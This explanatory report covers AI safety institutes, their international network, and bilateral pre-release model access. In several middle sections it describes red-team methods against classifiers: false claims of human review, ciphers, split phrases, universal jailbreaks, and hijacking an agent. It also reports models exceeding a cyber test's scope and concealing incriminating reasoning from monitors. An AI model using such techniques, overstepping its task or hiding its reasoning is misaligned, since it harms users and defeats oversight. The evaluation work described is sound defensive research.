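# Why AI safety institutes get early model access and sensitive data bilaterally rather than through their international network

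## What are AI safety institutes, and what is their international network?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. Companies that build the most capable models let a few institutes test new models before release, on terms each company agrees separately with each institute. Since November 2024, ten governments have also had a common forum for this work, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members share methods and run joint exercises, but companies and institutes mostly share unreleased models and confidential findings bilaterally rather than through the Network.

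AI models cross borders more easily than test results do. When a Californian company releases a new model online, people in Nairobi, Seoul and Paris can often use it the same day and are exposed to any weakness it has. Kenya, South Korea and France are all members of the Network, but membership does not entitle them to examine the model before its release.

### What an institute does

The UK created the first AI safety institute. Its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes what it has in common with the American and Japanese institutes. All three are technical bodies inside government that focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general,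 and none has regulatory powers. They do research, help to write standards and work with other governments, but their main work is safety evaluations. Their resources were very unequal from the start. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks related to a danger, such as finding a software flaw or planning a step in making a toxin, and score its answers. They may also try to get past its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests. This work takes skill and time. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a hurried test can understate a danger, because a model that fails a task under its default settings may manage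 it with better prompts.

If testers find a weakness before release, the developer can still retrain the model, strengthen a filter or delay the launch. After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still repair it, but people may already have exploited the weakness. If the company has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), it cannot withdraw them. Early results also give governments time to prepare. If tests show that a coming model is much better at breaking into computer networks, officials can warn hospitals and power companies before attackers can use it.

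Developers and private evaluators also test models, but the AI Security Institute argues that a state body can add expertise and information about national security. A company's staff may be unable to tell whether an answer about a weapon would help someone build one.

Some evidence suggests that early testing finds real problems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. That figure comes from the annual report of the institute's own department, and it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities developers fixed. Tests just before release can also come too late. In October 2026, UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

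Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before the developer releases it. Some developers first release a model only to approved organisations. An institute that receives the model at that stage gets it before the public does, but it does not have pre-deployment access. By then the developer has already judged the safeguards good enough for its first users, and any faults the testers find are in a product that people are using. When a government announces that its institute "has access" to a new model, readers therefore need the date and the terms to tell whether this is pre-deployment access.

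UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on developers' goodwill, and Araujo and colleagues noted early on that some analysts feared such close relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. The European Union's counterpart, the AI Office, by contrast, does the work of both a safety institute and a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

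The American institute has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the government's standards agency NIST. By June 2025 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an abbreviation NIST was still using in February 2026. Its current name is the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and UK AISI used the same full name in its October post. The latest change is in line with a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI remains the handier abbreviation. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

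### How the Network came about

The plan for a network dates from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to build one. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate".

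The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as host and first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists several joint outcomes: more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as faked images, an agreed outline for risk assessments, and the results of a first joint testing exercise, which used a model that Meta had already released.

According to the same fact sheet, the US government was also setting up a taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The taskforce included only US agencies: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. So as the United States launched the Network, it assigned the most sensitive tests to a national body.

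The ten members are:

- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- Singapore
- South Korea
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The members were still the same when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany and Italy, which had joined the earlier Seoul statement, have no seats of their own, though both belong to the EU. Kenya has a seat although it did not join that statement.

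China is not a member of the network. Araujo and colleagues mention a separate Chinese AI Safety Network, which in 2024 appeared to have relatively little government involvement. China's absence matters in practice because Chinese companies make some of the strongest models whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2. Z.ai had published the model's weights, so testers could examine it without an agreement with the company, but they cannot do this with unreleased models.

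At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, removing the word "safety", and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. It discussed best practice, public trust and adoption of AI, but did not mention the exchange of results from national tests.

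CAISI, the US member, has been more open about its aims. It takes part to promote technical practices that favour innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it intends to keep advocating for US interests in the network, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These aims do not rule out sharing sensitive findings with the other nine members, but they give CAISI little reason to do so, especially where one of the nine is a regulator.

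### What the members have promised

The founding text is a page long. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members name four areas of work, and each comes with its own escape clause:

| Area | What members plan to do | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on risks and capabilities, and share the most relevant results | "as appropriate" |
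| Testing | Work towards common best practices, which may include joint exercises and sharing results of domestic evaluations | "as appropriate" |
| Guidance | Help members take shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests | "where appropriate" |
| Inclusion | Share information and technical tools with countries in all regions | "where appropriate" |

The entry on testing comes closest to the sensitive material, and it is the most heavily qualified. The members plan only to work towards best practices, which may include sharing the results of their own evaluations as appropriate. Nobody is assigned to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the member that holds the results decides. Access to unreleased models is not mentioned.

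These public documents do not oblige members to share anything. They describe only what members "plan" and "intend" to do. They contain no list of information that members must share, no procedure for handling confidential material and no consequence for withholding findings. The announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 do not add any of these. Members could have a private understanding that goes further, but their public discussion does not suggest one. In February 2026 they still considered what evaluators should and should not share an open question, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The question was mainly how openly testers should describe methods that could help others reproduce a dangerous ability. If members already had a working rule for circulating such material among themselves, they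 would presumably have had part of an answer.

Outside writers also treat sharing information with the Network as the institutes' choice. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should, in their own interest, give the Network some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

The loose wording probably made the Network possible. Its members include a regulator with legal powers, institutes that depend on developers' consent, and governments with no leading AI company at home, so a binding duty to share would have meant something different for each. The leaders spoke of "reciprocity" at Seoul, and even a soft promise can create an expectation, but no rule entitles an institute to another member's findings.

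### Two places where information can stop

"Bilateral" covers two different links in this field. One runs from a developer to an institute, the other from one institute to another.

Suppose an American developer lets UK AISI test a model a month before release, and the testers discover that a series of questions gets the model to give working advice on growing a dangerous virus. Japan's institute would want to know, since people in Japan will soon be using the model, but it might not find out. The developer may have no agreement with the Japanese institute, in which case the institute's testers never see the model and cannot find the flaw themselves. UK AISI may also withhold what it found, either because its terms with the developer forbid onward sharing (passing information received from one party to a third) or because its own staff think the questions are too dangerous to circulate.

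In September 2026, the White House asked leading American developers to hold back new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. The disruption affected only the access that developers gave directly to an institute, so Network rules would not have applied even if the Network had any.

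An agreement in October covered the second link. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian governments undertook to exchange information on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models and to explore coordinated evaluations. For sensitive reporting they named "appropriate Five Eyes channels", referring to the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain and Canada both belong to the Network, and Britain coordinates it, but the announcement does not mention it. The announcement shows which route the two governments preferred for sensitive material, but it is only a statement of intent and does not show what they have since told each other.

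A law requiring developers to give more institutes access would not make those institutes share information with each other. A Network rule in favour of onward sharing would encourage them to, but it could make developers more guarded, since anything they told one institute might then reach all ten members.

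## What do developers give a national institute before release, and on what terms?

Developers have given the British and American institutes access ranging from ordinary use of an unreleased model to internal documents, draft filters and versions of the model without safeguards. They do this voluntarily and have published few of the terms. Deeper access lets testers find more serious faults. It also gives the institute secrets that the developer may not want anyone else to have, including the other members of the Network.

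### Levels of access

It helps to separate five kinds of access, from the shallowest to the deepest:

| What the developer provides | What a tester can learn | What the developer puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | What ordinary users will be able to get from it, and which tricks defeat its safeguards | Early news of the product and its abilities |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past them | A model that answers dangerous requests |
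| The model's written reasoning | How it reached an answer, and whether it held back or noticed a test | Text that a rival could use to train a competing model |
| Design and training information | Where the defences are probably weak, and whether the test questions were in the training data | Trade secrets, and a guide for attackers |
| Model weights | What further training would bring out, and how the model works inside | The whole model, which a thief could copy and run |

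At the lowest level of access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. *AI Safety Institutes*, an early commentary on the OECD's website, warned that this might not be enough for a thorough evaluation. The main problem is that a refusal reveals little about the model's ability. A model that refuses to describe how to grow a virus may or may not be capable of giving detailed instructions. To measure that ability, testers need a version that doesn't refuse, which developers often call "helpful-only".

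OpenAI gave UK AISI such versions in 2025, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic supplied models with protections ranging from none to full safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also compare the protected model's answers with the unprotected model's to judge how much dangerous help an attack had obtained.

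Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was holding back. In 2025, OpenAI described a narrower form of access, in which UK AISI could read the reasoning of the company's safety monitors, separate models that screen for biological misuse. Testers could then see why a monitor had caught one attack and design a more effective attack.

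An institute with access to a model's reasoning may learn less from it than it would have a year earlier, because that reasoning may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar finding.

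The design information that developers share has mostly been about safeguards. Anthropic gave the testers details of how its defences fit together, their known weaknesses, and content policies that included specific prohibited requests. It also showed them live scores from its classifiers, programs that rate how dangerous a piece of text looks. A tester who would otherwise know only whether an attempt failed can use the scores to see which wording came closer and keep going in that direction. OpenAI provided prototypes of unreleased safeguards and internal guidance on biological misuse, and it switched off parts of its defences, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of safeguards.

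Neither company's account mentions giving an institute a model's weights or training recipe. Anyone can work directly with the weights of a published model such as GLM-5.2. The developer of a closed model can offer part of that benefit by running modified versions on its own servers. OpenAI did something like this when it built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's results. Under this arrangement, the institute depends on the developer to make each version, but it holds no copy of the model that could be stolen.

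### From the Bletchley promise to written agreements

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* more vaguely describes leading companies as "agreeing to partner with the institute". No published text shows a company committing to submit its models, and the companies may have understood the agreement differently from Sunak.

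That made later complaints about broken promises hard to settle. In 2024 Politico and other outlets reported that companies were slow to provide the promised access, and critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their promises. The AI Security Institute said that year that it had tested a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true, since a first test is progress but falls well short of what Sunak had announced.

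A similar dispute arose over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025. Time magazine established that Google DeepMind had not given UK AISI access to the model before deployment, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Time that the company did share the model with the institute. Both statements could be true if the institute received the model only after its release.

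The American institute had put its arrangements in writing by then. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

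CAISI extended the scheme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests done after release as well as before. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

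According to the 2026 announcement, evaluators from across the US government can take part in testing a developer's model and give feedback through a taskforce of US agencies formed in 2024. The announcement also gives the agreements a purpose beyond safety, which is to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". CAISI could hardly share such findings with nine other governments, some of which are competitors.

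The British agreements of 2025 covered much more than testing. An early one, with Anthropic, was about using its Claude assistant in public services, as ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services and data centres before security, where it states that collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. Google DeepMind went further that December, promising in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The text doesn't specify whether this access will come before release, which had been the issue with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

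UK AISI and Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum that month. It provides for joint publications and shared access to data and ideas, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Google DeepMind (2025) listed "proprietary models" among the things it would share. One of the first research subjects was how to monitor a model's chain of thought. Such research can give an institute deep knowledge of a company's models even when no launch is near.

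The British government has published its memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. Both are voluntary and leave room for other, binding agreements, which could include confidentiality agreements. The public has only press releases about the American agreements. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, but the terms that govern the tests do not seem to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the developer can ask for deletions, how long access must last, or, most importantly for the Network, whether an institute may pass findings to a foreign counterpart.

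### One evaluation from start to finish

The best-documented case is the joint test that the American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Their long technical report describes most stages of the test.

Each institute had its own arrangements with Anthropic, and a third agreement connected the institutes to each other. The American and British governments had signed this third agreement on 1 April 2024, and the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test, but only on a "publicly accessible model", so their work with Claude went further than the published plan.

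The same memorandum provides for the institutes to share information across all their activities, in accordance with national laws, regulations "and contracts". If a developer's contract with one institute forbids onward sharing, the memorandum does not override it. A developer may therefore be able to decide what even the two closest partners share with each other.

The institutes tested the new model's ability to help with biological research, carry out cyber tasks, and develop software and AI, as well as the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with three models that were already public: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. This let them estimate how much danger the new release would add.

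For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent that could use software tools and take a series of steps. Their program sent the model a description of the task, ran the model's commands inside a sealed-off virtual computer, and returned each result so the model could take the next step. The seal matters because a model under test may be trying to break into something. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a cyber test that started on 25 July.

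US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had access to the model for a "limited period" before its release. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for anything that might have held the model back, such as a confusing prompt. They corrected these problems, then ran the full set and reviewed the results. The institutes warned that users with more time would probably find more thorough ways past the model's safeguards.

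Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model, so the company was the first outside reader. Neither the technical report nor NIST's summary specifies whether Anthropic had a right to edit the findings or block their publication, and only the unpublished agreements could settle that.

**Fixes and release.** Anthropic decided what to change at this stage and whether to release the model, which it did on 22 October. The institutes had no veto. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists no changes that the company made in response to the evaluation. The institutes added a disclaimer that nobody should take their results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

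The public summary of the findings came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model did. UK AISI left out its biology results, saying it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". US AISI published its own. It is not public whether UK AISI shared the missing results with US AISI or with any of the other institutes that met as a network for the first time that month.

### What the two institutes found together

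The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. These are the main scores from the two tests:

| Model tested | Institute and task | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: cyber tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
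| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | US: 40 public cyber challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: cyber tasks at technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | UK: cyber tasks at apprentice level | 46% or 36% | 46% |

Most of these scores are the share of tasks solved. In the American test of machine-learning skill, 0% means the model being repaired did not improve, and 100% means it improved as much as humans had managed. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The last row has two scores because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave 46% in their summary of the o1 findings and 36% in the detailed results.

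Small gaps in the table mean little. Claude's 32.5% on the 40 public challenges is 13 solved, only one fewer than a score of 35%. The result for o1 is stronger. With ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 18 of the 40, including three in cryptography that no comparison model solved, though the standard error was about eight percentage points. On the British cyber tasks, o1 did no better than the best existing model.

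The safeguard tests had clearer results. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse) on Claude, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and also routinely got past the safeguards. In biology, US AISI found that Claude did much worse than human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but with software tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. These models are now two years old and far behind current ones, but the tests show what institutes could learn from early access.

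The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their software to compensate, and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. They did not publish a safeguard test this time, presumably because the safeguards were unfinished. UK AISI again withheld its biology results.

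According to the o1 report, specialists from two other US bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, also read transcripts of the model's attempts at the cyber tasks. An American intelligence agency therefore saw early test material, presumably with OpenAI's consent, but there is no public sign that the institutes of Japan or France did.

These tests are the clearest known case of two institutes working on the same unreleased model, but they are weaker evidence of onward sharing than the word "joint" suggests. Each institute had its own access and ran its own tests, though they compared methods and helped each other interpret the findings. UK AISI used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private, and the US institute used a public set. The developer had already given both institutes access, so neither had to pass confidential information to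 an outsider. For the Network to run a test like this with ten members, the developer would have to give all ten access.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

By 2025 the work had shifted from testing models before each launch toward fixing problems continuously. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on 12 September that year.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked. It later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. Other defences at first seemed to make the flaws useless, but CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and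 impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Early access helped, but CAISI found these flaws in a product that was already public, so a test that ended on launch day would probably have missed them. The American agreements also cover the period after release, and this case suggests that the later access is useful.

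UK AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many dangerous requests. It also found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing its software, and to others by changing its enforcement or how it trained its classifiers. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards much stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

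Government testers examined the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful phrases into pieces that looked harmless. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one vulnerability. The company was in touch with the testers every day during critical periods.

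The companies wrote these accounts and chose which cases to include, and they have little reason to publicize flaws they could not fix, so the accounts are not a fair sample. Still, the examples are specific, and UK AISI publicly endorsed both accounts. The accounts are good evidence that the two institutes found real weaknesses and that developers acted on at least some of them, but much weaker evidence about how often testing leaves a serious flaw in place.

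The accounts also suggest a reason besides secrecy for keeping access to a few institutes, which is that providing it takes a lot of work. OpenAI did "bespoke work" to open its systems to UK AISI and built custom versions for it, and its engineers spent months in regular meetings. If ten institutes asked for the same, the developer's workload would rise steeply, and many of the reports might describe the same flaws. OpenAI recommends close partnerships with organisations that have "both the resources and incentives to rigorously evaluate AI systems". So far, few of the Network's members may meet that description. The workload does not explain why an institute that already has a finding would keep it from the others, since passing on a finished report takes little of the developer's time.

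### Who tested the models of 2026, and for how long?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published findings six days after the announcement, so it probably had the model beforehand, though the dates don't show how long it had for testing.

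A system card would be the natural place to look for such facts. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has a general section on outside testing, but it names no government and does not state how long access lasted. Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators received versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and that their input contributed to its decision to launch. It credits METR, a private evaluator, with testing the model's ability to automate AI research.

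US organisations tested Mythos 5.1 before its release but UK AISI did not, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A later review can still uncover problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted, but the institute could not test the model while Anthropic still had time to change the safeguards before launch. Because the British arrangements are voluntary, a company can give an institute one model and withhold a later one.

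OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the Anthropic card appeared. Its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company went through the "standard testing process together with the government" and that the government asked for no changes, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. Brockman presumably meant the US government. It is unclear from his remark how long the testers had, which version they received, or whether they found anything they chose not to raise.

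## What do the Network's members share with one another?

The Network's members share test methods, software, translations and lessons learned, and they try these out together, mostly on models that anyone can download. They have published three joint testing exercises, the last in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise as of October 2026.

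Shortly before the first meeting, the think tank The Future Society suggested in *Safer together* that members might recognise one another's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in several countries. The exercises have dealt with a more basic problem, which is that two institutes can test the same model and get different scores.

| Published | Models | Members that ran them | Languages | Subject |
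|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B (open weights) | US, UK, Singapore | 14, in one of three tests | Maths, reading, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (open weights) | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | 10 | Harmful requests, cyber tasks |
| July 2025 | Unnamed: one closed and one open for fraud and leaks, two open for cyber | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU | 9 | AI agents |

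### How one score moved by six points

For the first exercise, the three institutes used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The institutes knew that both were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but they wanted to compare their procedures, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

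On GSM8K, all three teams seemed to use the same method. They showed Llama eight solved problems, then asked it to write out its working before answering a new one. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom.

To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings. The first was parsing, in which a program picks out the final number from the model's several lines of working. The program can mark a correct number wrong if it is in a format the program isn't written to handle. The second was the token limit, which caps the length of the model's answer (a token is a word or part of one). A model that runs out of tokens before finishing its working gets no mark, even if the working was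 good, because it hasn't given an answer.

After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of its original errors came from the test set-up rather than the model's arithmetic. UK AISI's score stayed slightly lower, perhaps because it used different example problems.

Another institute that had received only the 89.9% figure might have ranked Llama below a model that scored 93%, even though Llama was better. This would do little harm in school maths, but in a test of hacking ability the same kind of mistake could make a dangerous model look safe. The three institutes caught the mistake because each could run the model and see the others' code and full logs. With an unreleased model, an institute may have agreed not to share the logs.

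The SQuAD2.0 scores also differed, but here nobody had made a mistake. The institutes measured F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Solved examples shown | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 |

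All three scores are sound, but they measure different things. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get from the model, while the American score is closer to what a user who put in more effort could get. The scores differ by as much as nine points, which is more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over its best rival on most tasks in the early American and British tests. Those comparisons could still be fair, because each institute tested the competing models itself. They would be much less informative if one model's score had come from the American institute and the other's from the British one.

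### Translation and the trouble with automatic judges

All ten members had some part in the second exercise. Singapore led the work on languages with Japan, and the results came out in time for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in full. Members started from about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on these and had a third model judge whether each response was acceptable. Staff from the other institutes then checked the judgments in languages they knew.

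Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The published results don't show which was which. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, though, English scored lower than some other languages, by as much as 14 points for one model.

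The judge model was less reliable than it first appeared. Its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, and the disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge had accepted a response that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The response explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

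Translation raised a further problem, since even a perfectly translated prompt may no longer test what it was meant to test. Canada's team was judging Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts asked for help in breaching copyright, including one about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Copyright on Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have breached it there. A reviewer who followed the English marking scheme would have counted a harmless answer as a failure.

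These results come from a single run in each language, with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little. The disagreements between the judge and the reviewers are better evidence, and they suggest that a safety score for Japanese or Telugu depends heavily on who or what did the scoring.

UK AISI led a separate strand on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark France had developed for internal use. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts in advance this time, which made the results quicker to review. According to a version of the summary that the Network issued in Paris, the French benchmark had 13,000 prompts, and UK AISI ran each one ten times. Neither version gives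 the model's scores.

The French benchmark is the clearest public case of one member giving another something outsiders could not get. But France owned the benchmark, so no company had to agree to share it.

### Testing agents in 2025

Nine members, all except the United States, took part in the third joint testing exercise, which was on AI agents. They published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

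Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others contained traps, such as an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, which the testers had hidden in a file the agent had to read. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction and finished the job. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to email a person who shared a name with someone else in the address book. In that case, the agent could pass by asking which person the user meant.

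*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46% for the larger, closed model and 23% for the smaller, open one. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The report does not name the closed model or state whether it was already on the market. It was probably a commercial product, since Singapore and South Korea both ran it and nothing in the report suggests that either had special access.

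A pass did not always mean that the agent had behaved safely. On tests for information leaks, the open model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team thought the model was harder to trick in Farsi because it was worse at following hidden instructions in that language. The team also saw agents start harmful tasks in Farsi but fail to finish them because they could not use the translated tools. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An institute that saw only these pass rates might conclude that the open model was safer in Farsi.

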